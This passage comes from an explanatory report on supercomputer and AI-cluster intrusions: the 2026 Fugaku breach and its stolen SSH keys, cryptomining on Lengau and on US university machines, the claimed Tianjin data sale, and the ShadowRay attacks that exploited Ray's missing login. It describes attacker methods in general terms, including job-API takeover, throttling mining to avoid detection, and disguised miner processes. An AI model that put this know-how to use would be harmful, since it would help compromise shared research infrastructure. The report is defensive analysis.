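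Four days later RIKEN had also found traces of access to Fugaku users' postal addresses, employers or universities, telephone numbers and "other attributes" from the registration form, and to records of how it had checked each user's identity. According to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026), RIKEN found these traces partly by using AI to analyze its logs. It had no evidence of misuse but decided to act as though the data had leaked.

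The unspecified attributes could be sensitive. 理化学研究所's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利用者及び HPCI-ID 保有者の個人に関するデータの取扱について* (2020), a policy RIKEN has since amended several times, lists the data it collects about users, including nationality, place of residence, information relevant to export controls, and a copy of an identity document such as a passport or driving license. RIKEN also records whether the user, a family member living with them, their employer or a research partner belongs to a military organization. RIKEN says that the exposed identity records name only the type of document each user presented, and that it has not confirmed a leak of the documents themselves. It has not itemized the other attributes, so users can't tell from the public reports whether they included the export-control information.

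An earlier intrusion may also have exposed HPCI users. In *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), the University of Tokyo's computing center (東京大学情報基盤センター) announced that someone had gained administrator access to a temporary server that managed HPCI accounts. The intrusion lasted from 15 September to 5 October 2021, and the center thought about 400 users' IDs and encrypted passwords might have leaked.

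Rikyu's part in the 2026 case is poorly documented. The machine had gone into full operation on 14 October, less than four weeks before the intrusion, and RIKEN's computing center announced its opening on 13 November, the day it confirmed the breach. The titles of RIKEN's November reports refer to unauthorized access to both Fugaku and Rikyu, but the only Rikyu loss RIKEN describes is users' names and addresses, which were in the same login system as those of Fugaku users. RIKEN hasn't said whether it also stopped Rikyu, and its second report gave no new information about the 375 people.

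### 430 keys to other people's machines

RIKEN said in its first report that the intruder might have taken private keys and cloud access keys from home directories, but gave no number. In its second report, it gave a total of 430 keys, made up of 233 private keys without a passphrase and 197 with one. The total includes no cloud access keys, so either the intruder took none or RIKEN has not counted them.

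Of the Fugaku keys, 54% had no passphrase, compared with 61.7% in the study by Schechter and colleagues, but the samples are too different to show that users have become more careful. The Fugaku keys came only from some users' directories on a remote supercomputer. People often keep a key on such a machine so that a script can copy data for them, and a passphrase makes that harder to automate. The intruder may also have preferred unprotected keys.

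Because a thief can guess passphrases, RIKEN also asked the owners of the other 197 keys to disable them on every system that accepted them and to create new ones.

This left users with much of the cleanup. RIKEN's security white paper makes the center responsible for the part of the system the intruder came in through, and users responsible for what the intruder took.

### Did the stolen keys work?

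RIKEN confirmed in its first report that the intruder had tried to connect to other systems with some of the stolen credentials. On 20 November, RIKEN reported traces of outside connections. Kobe daily 神戸新聞's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026) took this to mean that the intruder had connected to outside systems in some cases. GameBusiness.jp's account of the December paper again mentions only attempts.

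The difference may just be loose wording. A firewall at RIKEN can record a connection to another center without recording whether that center accepted the key. Investigators would need the other center's logs to find out, and RIKEN said it was working with other organizations to look for further damage. It has not named the systems or said whether any login succeeded. Apart from these connections, it has found no misuse of the keys.

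On the day the breach became public, Kyoto University's computing department decided to turn on MFA for the university's own supercomputer, to keep out anyone holding a key stolen from Fugaku. The only available report of this is 凤凰网's summary of Nikkei Asia. Nothing in it suggests that the intruder had tried to enter Kyoto's machine.

Requiring MFA made sense because it didn't rely on every researcher replacing their keys. If Kyoto had only asked for new keys, one person who missed the email could have left the thief with a usable key. With MFA, the thief would also need that person's second proof of identity. The change was much faster than the one European centers made in 2020, when they had intruders on their own machines and had to replace everyone's credentials before reopening.

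### A warning five days before the intrusion

On 5 November, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, part of the Cabinet Secretariat, had asked businesses to tighten their security after a series of data leaks. It said attackers appeared to be searching the internet on a large scale for exposed websites and similar entry points, and were very likely using AI to study their targets and break in. Intruders had reached administration pages open to the internet and functions their owners had never meant to make public. The office asked organizations to review what outsiders could reach and minimize it. 日本時事新聞 also linked the warning to attackers who combine several low-risk weaknesses.

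The resemblance to Fugaku is obvious, but RIKEN has not attributed any part of the intrusion to AI. The published accounts of its findings mention AI only as a tool for defenders, in the log analysis and in plans for better protection. An AI system could well be good at finding settings that are harmless separately and dangerous together, but so could a patient person. In 2004, Stakkato exploited careless file-sharing settings by hand to spread from one machine to the next.

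Even if RIKEN had acted on the warning within five days, that probably would not have prevented the breach either. A simple inventory of public pages would have found the dashboard, but RIKEN meant it to be public, so reviewers would have found the problem only if they had also checked which internal systems its server could reach. An education ministry official told Nikkei Asia that the growth of threats had accelerated so much in recent months that expanding existing security measures was no longer enough.

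### What RIKEN must change before Fugaku returns

RIKEN first said the restart depended on fixing the supposed software flaw, rebuilding the servers and revising the network. In the report of 20 November, it made separating public services from the management network a condition of the restart. This separation suits a breach caused by badly combined settings, because a mistake in a public page's settings can't expose the supercomputer if the page's server has no path to the management network. RIKEN adopted this measure two weeks before it publicly corrected its explanation of the cause.

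RIKEN also plans to use AI in its defenses and to change how it divides work with its maintenance contractor so that both can react faster in an emergency. It promised a reform plan and a committee, including outside experts, to investigate. By 22 November it had not announced the committee's members or a starting date. It has explained the case to police in Saitama and Hyogo prefectures.

When RIKEN presented its paper on 3 December, Fugaku had been out of service for 19 days, compared with ten for ARCHER in 2020, and there was still no date for its return. RIKEN has published no estimate of the cost. Fugaku's annual budget averages about 38 million yen a day, so 19 days of normal operation would cost some 730 million yen ($4.6 million). This is only a rough measure of the lost service, because an idle machine uses less electricity and the figure leaves out the investigation, the individual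 notices to 4,222 users and the work of replacing keys at other institutions.

The data that the intruder may have taken includes files users had stored on Fugaku, but RIKEN says it has found no concrete evidence that research results left the institute. It was also checking whether the files contained personal information about third parties. According to Xinhua, Nikkei Asia warned that a leak of companies' and universities' advanced research would seriously damage Japanese industry and science.

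RIKEN has not publicly identified a suspect or a motive. Whoever broke in collected keys and tried to use them elsewhere, which resembles the earlier intrusions where the only visible aim was access to more machines. But the keys would have been just as useful to someone looking for industrial secrets, since many of Fugaku's users do related work on other supercomputers.

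## Which other supercomputers have been misused, and by whom?

In several other cases, the purpose is clearer than at Fugaku. Intruders mined cryptocurrency on South Africa's flagship supercomputer in May 2026, and American prosecutors accuse two Canadians of mining on university machines in the United States. An anonymous seller is offering what may be a huge collection of files from a Chinese supercomputing center. A researcher used his own account to mine cryptocurrency at two centers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), so resetting passwords would not have kept him out.

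### Lengau, hit twice in a week

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) launched the Lengau cluster in June 2016. The cluster has 1,368 compute nodes with 32,832 processor cores. The CHPC is part of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a public research organization.

On 25 May 2026, users of the CHPC's cluster noticed that the whole system was performing badly, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa’s flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026), which drew on the center's emails to them. The CHPC immediately shut down the nodes, restored the original software on all of them and let users back in. Two days after the incident, it told users it was still investigating the cause of the "suspected compromise".

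Another attack followed on Saturday 30 May. The CHPC took Lengau offline and cut it off from the internet, expecting the investigation to take up to two days. By 2 June it expected the cluster to stay down until at least 8 June. The storage system was also down, so researchers couldn't access their files.

Restoring a compute node removes anything an intruder installed on it, but not programs hidden in users' home directories or flaws in the original software, and stolen passwords still work. The CHPC had reopened Lengau before it knew the cause, and after the second attack it told users that the intruders had probably obtained usernames, passwords and private keys. Those credentials could explain how soon the second attack came, though it isn't known whether the same people carried out both. The Swedish center NSC had a similar experience in 2004, when its intruder came back within a week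 of a complete password change.

The CHPC and its parent organization, the CSIR, described the damage differently. In its emails, the CHPC listed data on the file system among the things "likely compromised". A CSIR spokesman, quoted in The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline*, said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised users' research data. Both statements can be true if the CHPC meant that the intruders could have read the files and the CSIR meant that it had found no sign that they did. It was safer for researchers with confidential data on Lengau to act on the CHPC's warning.

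The CSIR also stressed that Lengau was separate from its other computer systems, so the breach had not affected its own research data.

Neither organization has published the intruders' earnings. MyBroadband used an online calculator to estimate that Lengau's ordinary compute nodes could mine thousands of rand worth of Monero a day, or at most several hundred dollars. The nine GPU nodes would have added only 51 rand. The emails did not say which coin the intruders were mining or on how many nodes. To earn close to the maximum, they would have had to take over most of the machine, which users were bound to notice.

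### What the minister told Parliament

In August the science minister, Blade Nzimande, replied in writing to a member of Parliament who had asked which technical and governance failures had allowed the breach. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed* that he blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Some components were aging or technically constrained, and the original vendors no longer fully supported some of them.

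Vendors usually stop patching a component when they stop supporting it. The center can then isolate the component, replace it or accept the risk. By August, South Africa was preparing an upgrade, according to w.media's *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade* (2026).

Age is only part of the explanation, however. Nzimande's remedies include reviews of user accounts, tighter control of administrators' access, better patch management and a more strictly divided network, much of which staff could have done on a ten-year-old machine. He also promised that executives would hear about such incidents faster, which suggests that the reporting had been too slow. The reply does not identify the flaws or explain how the intruders first got in, so it is of little help to other centers with old equipment.

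The CSIR, which owns the computing center, began an internal review to decide who was accountable. It brought in what Nzimande called an independent team for the forensic work, but the specialists came from the CSIR's own defense and security division, outside the computing center. Nzimande said the new measures would also undergo independent checks.

The planned changes included monitoring for "abnormal compute workloads". In May, users had noticed the abnormal workload because it slowed down their jobs.

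### The alleged miners from Canada

On 28 October 2026 Canada extradited a 35-year-old man from Saskatoon to the United States. American prosecutors accuse him and a 41-year-old man from Ontario of breaking into computers at universities in New York, Tennessee, North Carolina and Massachusetts between June 2016 and December 2019. A grand jury indicted both men in April 2022, according to Kapko (2026) in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*.

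If the charges are true, outsiders were mining on American university supercomputers well before the European incidents of 2020.

According to prosecutors, the two men looked for institutions that owned supercomputers and then researched weaknesses in their networks. They rented servers in Europe and the United States under false names, stole login credentials, and installed rootkits and mining software. Greig (2026) wrote in *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking schools* that they also hid behind computers they had already captured from another victim. At the peak, ten computers were mining for them. The indictment alleges that at least one was a supercomputer and that its owner lost much of the machine's processing power.

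The coin was Electroneum, which *A Saskatoon man is being held in a U.S. jail awaiting trial* (MacLean, 2026) called obscure. Officials have not said how much of it the men mined. The Canadian judge who approved the extradition put the estimated cost of repairing one of the supercomputers at more than $300,000.

The man from Saskatoon denies taking part. He told the Canadian court that he and the other man were partners in an unrelated business, and that his partner had access to the servers used in the attack. He says he learned of the intrusions only after they had begun. American investigators have his Google searches for security flaws in the target computers, but he says he was trying to find out what his partner was doing.

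The dates of the searches therefore matter more than their content. The defendant argues that he began looking up high-performance computing at one of the universities only during the attack. Earlier searches would fit the prosecutors' claim that the men chose their targets together. The extradition judge thought the other man appeared to be the principal actor, but extradition judges don't decide guilt. The defendant is in custody awaiting a detention hearing on 7 January, and the other man is still contesting extradition in Ontario.

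### The files from Tianjin

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin opened in 2009 as the first of its kind in China and has more than 6,000 clients, some of them defense organizations. On 6 February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted sample files on Telegram and claimed to have a collection of aerospace, military, biological and nuclear fusion research. The collection supposedly exceeds 10 petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes. The seller asked for thousands of dollars for a limited preview and hundreds of thousands for everything.

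The fullest account is *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, by CNN reporter Yee. CNN could not verify where the files came from. It asked China's science ministry and internet regulator for comment, but the article includes no answer from either.

The samples appeared to contain documents marked "secret" in Chinese, technical files, and simulations and images of bombs and missiles. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, examined them and said they were "exactly what I would expect to see" from the center. He was struck by how many different kinds of customer they seemed to come from. This variety is a good reason to suspect a shared facility, because a thief who had broken into a single aircraft manufacturer would be unlikely to also have bioinformatics data. But a seller could also have assembled the samples from several smaller thefts.

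Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, contacted someone on Telegram who claimed to be the intruder. This person said they had entered through a compromised VPN, a service that gives outside users an encrypted connection to an internal network. They said they then used a botnet, a group of machines running automated programs, to copy the data over about six months. Cary, who did not find the method particularly remarkable, explained that defenders are less likely to notice small flows of data to many servers than a large flow to one.

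The claimed amount is harder to believe than the theft itself. Copying 10 petabytes in six months means moving about 55 terabytes a day, or roughly 5 gigabits per second, nonstop. A fast research network can carry that, and a center with thousands of clients sends out a lot of data anyway. But splitting the flow among many destinations doesn't reduce the total, which a center can measure at its internet connection. The thief would also have needed the equivalent of 500 hard disks of 20 terabytes each to store the files.

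The samples make it plausible that someone obtained real files from the Tianjin center, but they don't show how large the collection is, and the account of how the intruder got in comes only from the seller. A seller has a reason to exaggerate, and Stakkato's boasts about his thefts were unreliable even though he had nothing to sell.

Hofer thought only state intelligence services could use so much data. Cary suspected that many governments that would want the data already had it.

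### The researcher who mined bitcoin on federal grants

None of these intruders had any right to use the machines. In an American case from the early years of bitcoin, however, the miner had an account and used computing time meant for NSF-funded research projects.

The NSF's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates misuse of the agency's money, described the case in its *Closeout Memorandum* (2021). On a weekend, staff at one of the two supercomputing centers noticed unusual behavior in the researcher's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They ended the connection and checked whether someone had stolen the account. When they contacted the researcher, he said he had started the processes himself.

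NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014) made public the case of a researcher who had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000, according to the passages quoted in Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins*. He said that he had been running tests, but neither university had authorized any, and both concluded that he had misused their systems.

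*US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer* (Alexander and Cohen, 2014) reported, based on the document's heading, that the inspector general recommended a government-wide suspension. CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014) described the result as a ban on working with the US government.

According to a later issue of NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*, an auction of the bitcoin brought the NSF almost $820,000, more than five times the value of the computing time. The gain was luck, because the price of bitcoin had risen enormously since he mined the coins. The money also came years too late to help any researchers whose jobs had waited while he was mining.

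### Telling a miner from a scientist

Most of the defenses in the earlier cases check whether the person using an account owns it. A researcher who mines with his own account logs in from his usual address, can supply a second proof of identity, and doesn't need root because he is already allowed to submit jobs. The NSF-funded center caught its miner with a check for stolen accounts, but only because he had left a foreign connection open. If he had worked from his office on a weekday, the same check might have found nothing.

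The center then has to check the jobs against its scheduler's records, which show who ran each job, how many processors it used, for how long, and which project's allocation it used. Staff can compare these records with what the project said it would need, and a project leader may notice that a colleague has used a month's allowance in a weekend. But a miner who takes a little at a time will look like any other user in the totals.

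A job profile gives more detail, recording how a job uses the processors, memory, network and storage while it runs. In a climate simulation, the nodes constantly exchange results and regularly write large files. A mining program, even a renamed one, works separately on each node, keeps the processors steadily busy and writes almost nothing to storage.

Some legitimate jobs have a similar profile. A physicist, for example, may run thousands of independent copies of one calculation with different random numbers and save only a short result from each. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to ask the user what the job is for, and someone who knows the project has to judge the answer.

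Misuse by administrators is harder to detect, because they can start programs on a compute node without going through the scheduler, which leaves no job to profile. The center can still compare the scheduler's records with the load on each machine and investigate any node that is busy with no assigned job. Electricity use is a weaker clue. On a full supercomputer, mining mostly takes processor time from other jobs, so total power consumption may hardly change.

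## How were exposed Ray clusters taken over?

If an operator left a Ray cluster open to the internet, anyone with its address could run programs on it, because the software had no login. In most of the university cases, intruders first needed somebody's account. Intruders have used exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, mainly to mine cryptocurrency, although the machines also held passwords, access tokens and AI models.

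Most of the public evidence comes from Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks on running programs. Oligo described one campaign in March 2024, which it called ShadowRay, and another in November 2025. It named none of the victims, and it is the only published source for some important figures, such as the value of the hijacked machines.

### How Ray runs a job

Ray is open-source software that spreads a program over many machines. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, wants this to be "as straightforward as writing Python code", its co-founder Robert Nishihara said when Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation. Developers use Ray to train models, adjust existing ones and answer users' queries. Oligo Security, citing Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

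A Ray cluster has a head node and usually several worker nodes. The head node keeps track of the workers and coordinates the program that runs on them, much as the scheduler does on a supercomputer. It also runs the dashboard, a website where developers can watch their jobs and read the output. The dashboard's server also accepts new jobs through an interface called the Jobs API. A developer's program sends it a request containing a command, which can be anything a person could type at the machine, and the cluster runs it.

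Ray had no login for this interface until November 2025. Anyone who could open the dashboard could submit jobs and delete other people's, according to *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in the security company Wiz's vulnerability database. Ray's security documentation explains that Ray also doesn't isolate jobs from one another or control what one developer can do to another's work. Many of the clusters that Oligo examined ran with root privileges, so intruders there didn't need to escalate theirs.

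This does little harm on a closed network. But Oligo found that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a popular system for running software on clusters, encouraged operators to let the dashboard accept connections from any network. Many ready-made configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub did the same. That left a firewall as the only barrier between the dashboard and the internet. Google Cloud told its customers to restrict which machines could reach the interface, and to limit each cluster's permissions and resources so that a hijacker would have less to use.

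### Four fixes and a dispute

The security company Bishop Fox found the missing login in August 2023, according to Wiz. Five flaws in Ray, reported by Bishop Fox, the company Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex, became public in late November. Each had a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog that security tools use. Anyscale had already fixed four of them or did so within days, but it declined to fix the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was the missing login.

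The CVE numbers for Ray's flaws are easy to confuse, and Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* used CVE-2023-48022 for a different flaw. The same article reported Bishop Fox's warning that an intruder on a cloud-hosted cluster could get powerful credentials for the owner's cloud account.

Anyscale explained in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send. One flaw the company had fixed let a malformed web address make the dashboard run code. This was clearly a bug, but it gave an attacker no additional power, because anyone able to send that address could also have asked Ray directly to run the same code. Anyscale therefore wanted operators to keep untrusted people away from the whole cluster. It feared that a built-in login would give operators a "facade of security" and lead them to neglect the surrounding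 network.

Anyscale was right that a password on the dashboard alone would not have secured a Ray cluster, because the machines also control one another through several internal services that would have stayed open. The login that Anyscale eventually built had to cover all of them. Even Oligo's researchers agree that Ray is safe to use on a trusted network. Supercomputers similarly rely on the login node to keep strangers out.

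The case against Anyscale concerns operators who make no decision at all. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper about decoy servers that imitate AI services, argues that carelessness alone doesn't explain why services are exposed. Developers of AI software often assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one, and predictably, some operators don't. Others don't know there is anything to protect. Oligo discussed the problem with industry experts who had never heard of the Jobs API. A firewall also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, where a single infected laptop could be enough to take over every GPU in the cluster.

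Even without a login to rely on, enough operators failed to put their clusters on a private network that intruders kept finding exposed ones for years. This weakens Anyscale's argument that a login would give operators false confidence. A login would have been the only obstacle to intruders on badly run networks, and it would have added a second on well-run ones. Anyscale conceded in 2023 that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release, but did not call its absence a flaw.

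### Did the dispute hide the flaw?

Because Anyscale rejected the report, the CVE catalog marks CVE-2023-48022 as "disputed". The label does not indicate who is right, and the flaw still has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Oligo said that many scanners ignore disputed entries, so companies that relied on those scanners did not know they were at risk. It called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability", hence the name ShadowRay.

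Oligo's best evidence is that OSV, Google's public database of flaws in open-source software, had no entry for CVE-2023-48022 in March 2024. OSV has since added an entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, which is still labeled disputed and includes Anyscale's position that the vulnerability report is irrelevant because Ray is meant to run only in a strictly controlled network.

Oligo did not list the scanners that skipped the flaw or show that any victim had used one. It also has a commercial interest in the argument, because its product monitors running programs and competes with tools that look for known flaws in installed software. Those tools could not have recommended a fixed version, because none existed, and many could not have detected whether a firewall protected the cluster. A warning might still have led some owners to check.

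### What Oligo found on the dashboards

Intruders got in through the Ray dashboards, which also list past jobs and their commands. Oligo's researchers found the intruders' commands in these lists. Some commands to start a miner included the intruder's username and password for the mining service.

The oldest trace dates from 5 September 2023, when an intruder's job opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the intruder's that gives the intruder a command line. The earliest cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024. Oligo said that some machines had been under attack for at least seven months, though the time from the first trace to its report in March was slightly less. Either period is several times longer than the 47 days that an intrusion went undetected at the University of Oslo in 2011.

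The first trace also predates the public disclosure of the flaw by almost three months. The intruders could have found the method without knowing of Bishop Fox's discovery, because Ray's documentation describes job submission as an ordinary feature. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attacks, gives the same starting month but cites Oligo for it, so it does not independently confirm the date.

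Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The victims included medical, video-analytics, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical companies, and what Oligo called elite educational institutions. Most of the clusters it reported already had miners or reverse shells. Oligo notified many of the owners but did not publish how they responded or whether any had already noticed the intruders.

Developers commonly put an AI program's credentials for other services in settings that anyone who controls the program can read. On the hijacked clusters, Oligo found:

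- OpenAI tokens, which an intruder could use to spend a company's credit;
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, some of which allowed their holder to replace a company's models;
- tokens for the payment service Stripe and the messaging service Slack;
- passwords to production databases;
- private SSH keys that opened other machines in the same cluster;
- administrator rights over Kubernetes and access to cloud accounts.

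Some clusters were answering customers' queries at the time. An intruder could have read the queries, changed the answers, or copied the models.

Most of these are things intruders could have done. The job lists do show several cases of intruders reading the files that held the machines' encrypted passwords. Oligo wrote that sensitive information had leaked, but it didn't report any particular database being copied, payment diverted or model altered. The owners still had to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, as RIKEN did with the keys on Fugaku.

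The mining left better evidence. Intruders installed several programs, including XMRig, a common Monero miner. Some copies ran only in memory, so a search of the disk would not have found them. Other programs mined Zephyr, a lesser-known coin. Oligo traced one intruder's account to a Zephyr mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the coins. The account ranked 148th out of 3,216. It had clearly earned something, but that rank is not extraordinary for someone with access to hundreds of clusters. The intruder may have had other accounts or controlled only some of the clusters.

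### Almost a billion dollars' worth of machines

Oligo estimated that the computing power of the machines that might have been compromised was worth "almost a billion USD".

The only price Oligo gave was for renting GPU machines from Amazon, which could cost up to $858,480 a year each. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo did not say how many machines it had counted, how many had GPUs of that class, or what period the estimate covered. One of the hijacked machines it showed had A6000 cards, which are much cheaper than the GPUs in Amazon's most expensive machines.

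The owners' actual losses depend on how much computing the miners took, for how long, and what it cost to rebuild the machines and replace the credentials. Oligo published none of these figures. It also sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a high estimate. The evidence supports the claim that many machines were hijacked, some of them expensive, but it does not support a total in dollars.

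### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo found a new campaign that exploited the same lack of a login requirement. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes the campaign to different intruders, who used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

The intruders found clusters by sending a small test job to many addresses. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a public testing service, which sent the cluster's address to the intruders. This let them ignore servers where their commands did not work. The intruders in the first campaign had used the same service.

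A larger program then counted the cluster's processors and GPUs. The intruders used Ray's built-in features to reach the worker nodes. Any Ray program can list the machines in the cluster and assign work to a particular one, and theirs assigned the malware to every machine. Stakkato, by contrast, had needed stolen passwords, badly configured file sharing and a lot of manual work to move through a network in 2004.

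The malware also made compromised clusters send test jobs to Ray dashboards elsewhere. Lumelsky and Elbaz called the result a self-propagating botnet, but they did not show that the malware spread without the intruders' help. In the sequence they described, the attacker received the reply to each test and then sent the full program, though this could have been automatic.

### Malware with a version history

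The intruders kept their programs on GitLab, a site where developers store code and track changes to it. Hijacked machines downloaded the current version every 15 minutes, so the intruders could update all of them by changing one file. They kept a separate version for machines in China, where downloads from foreign sites can fail. Because the files were public, Oligo's researchers could read each change the intruders made.

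GitLab removed the intruders' account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November they had set up a replacement on GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the intruders opened another within two hours. The removals interrupted the delivery of new malware, but they could not close the exposed dashboards or stop the miners already running.

Lumelsky and Elbaz suspected that a language model had written some of the code because it contained long explanations, pointless status messages, and a comment that read like the answer to a specific request. Somebody later removed the comments. Their suspicion is plausible, but people also write untidy code with too many comments, and they offered no other evidence. Using a language model probably made less difference than the headline "AI to attack AI" suggests, since the intruders also used published demonstrations of the attack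 and needed only one ordinary request to the dashboard to get in.

The job lists may have helped the attackers more. When one of their programs failed, the dashboard showed the error message, so they could correct the program and submit it again.

### Staying below the limit

The malware requested 60% of a cluster's processors and GPUs. The owner's jobs could continue on the rest, and a chart of total use would look less suspicious than if every machine were fully used.

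The mining was still easy to see on individual machines despite the limit. On one cluster with more than a thousand nodes, about 60% of the machines were running at full capacity. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw 99% processor use on several clusters. An administrator who checked one of those machines would have noticed the load but might not have identified the cause, because the miners were named after ordinary Linux processes. The miners also encrypted their traffic and sent it over the connection type that web browsers use.

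GPU mining was less visible on the dashboard. On one cluster, Ray showed 0% GPU use while a miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the miner ran as a separate process that Ray did not count. Administrators can detect such mining by checking the GPUs directly.

Intruders also competed with one another for the same clusters. The malware stopped other miners and blocked their access to mining pools. One version stopped any process that used more than a quarter of the processor, unless it recognized the process as its own miner. Lumelsky and Elbaz say this often killed the owners' work too. Owners are likely to investigate when their jobs keep dying, so this tactic undermined the 60% limit, which helped keep the mining hidden. The group also had a tool for overwhelming websites with connections, which it may have used against rival mining pools.

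Cryptocurrency mining was again the clearest source of income, and the intruders reached first place in one pool of more than 100 miners. But the clusters also held files that could be worth far more. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that intruders took the password to a company's production database. The researchers also found a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets that was accessible from a hijacked server. They did not say that anyone had copied it. They wrote that the archive would expand to petabytes, which is very unlikely because the data would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 4,000.

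They valued the cluster with more than a thousand nodes at $3 million to $4 million a year at Amazon-style rental prices. That is less than $4,000 per machine, compared with the $858,480 that Oligo quoted in 2024. Most hijacked machines may have rented for something in between, but the difference shows how much the earlier estimate depends on the type of machine assumed.

### Were there really 230,000 exposed servers?

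Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. They had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, and they noted that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* later described a campaign that had scanned more than 230,000 servers, although Oligo's count was of exposed servers.

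The number is doubtful even as a count of exposed servers. Oligo's charts come from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet for connected machines. Oligo gives both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000" in the same article. It also describes the growth since the first campaign both as tenfold and as a rise from a few thousand, but a tenfold rise from a few thousand would be well short of 200,000.

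Other scans produced very different results. The scanning company Censys found 315 machines with an exposed Ray dashboard on 28 March 2024, according to its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), cited in *InferD*, used another scanning service, FOFA, and found 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of AI software, including Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers queries with a model. In August 2026 an account for FOFA advertised more than a million results for Ray dashboards alone, according to a post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593*.

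| Date | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo | Exposed Ray servers | "Thousands" |
| 28 March 2024 | Censys | Machines with an exposed Ray dashboard | 315 |
| 2025 | *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, through FOFA | Public services of 15 AI frameworks, including Ray Serve | 320,102 |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz, through Shodan | Exposed Ray servers | More than 200,000 or 230,000 |
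| August 2026 | FOFA, through Intruder | Search results for Ray dashboards | More than 1 million |

The two figures from March 2024 may be compatible. A cluster normally has one dashboard but can have many machines, so 315 dashboards could belong to clusters with thousands of machines. Some owners may also have closed their dashboards after Oligo warned them. The 315 also fits Oligo's statement that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters, but if both are right, intruders must have compromised a large share of the exposed clusters.

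The later figures are harder to explain. A rise from 315 dashboards to over a million in 29 months seems too large to come from new installations alone. If there were 230,000 real Ray servers, they would equal more than two thirds of all the services the 2025 study found for 15 frameworks, though this comparison is rough because many clusters don't run Ray Serve and the study came out six months before Oligo's count.

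Decoys are one likely reason. Scanners recognize software by its responses, so a honeypot that imitates Ray looks like a Ray server. One operator can run a honeypot at many addresses, and some honeypots imitate many services at once. Interest in ShadowRay would have given researchers a reason to set up more honeypots. A reliable count would have to separate decoys from working clusters, but Oligo didn't publish that breakdown, and the FOFA post gave only the number of results.

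The 230,000 figure is therefore best read as the number of search results in November 2025. The number of real clusters among them is unknown and could be far smaller. Oligo has not published how many clusters IronErn440 took over.

### A login, two years after the promise

Anyscale first responded to ShadowRay by releasing a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. According to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, a summary of Anyscale's announcement, the tool checks for open ports (numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections) but can't confirm which program is using them. It helped operators who already suspected a problem, but not those who had forgotten about the cluster.

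Anyscale added the promised login in Ray 2.52.0. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's report on the second campaign and nearly two years after the promise. Saglam acknowledged that anyone with network access to the dashboard had been able to interact with the cluster, which was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

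The login uses a token, a long secret that every machine and user of the cluster shares. A developer's program sends the token with each request, and Ray rejects requests without it, including those to the dashboard, job submission and the internal services. The token has to be on every machine, so the login is harder to add to a large existing cluster than to a new one. According to Ray's setup guide, recent versions of the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes can create and distribute the token automatically.

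Ray 2.52.0 left the login off unless the operator turned it on. Saglam had described the login as "an opt-out", which normally means a feature is on by default. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, published a separate advisory about this default and gave it a severity score of 9.3. The old dispute had partly shifted from whether Ray should have a login to whether operators should have to enable it.

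Anyscale has since changed the default in stages. Ray 2.59 turned on the login by default for local clusters, which developers typically start from a script on their own machines. Operators of multi-machine clusters still had to turn it on themselves. According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, a head node started without a token displayed a warning but still ran.

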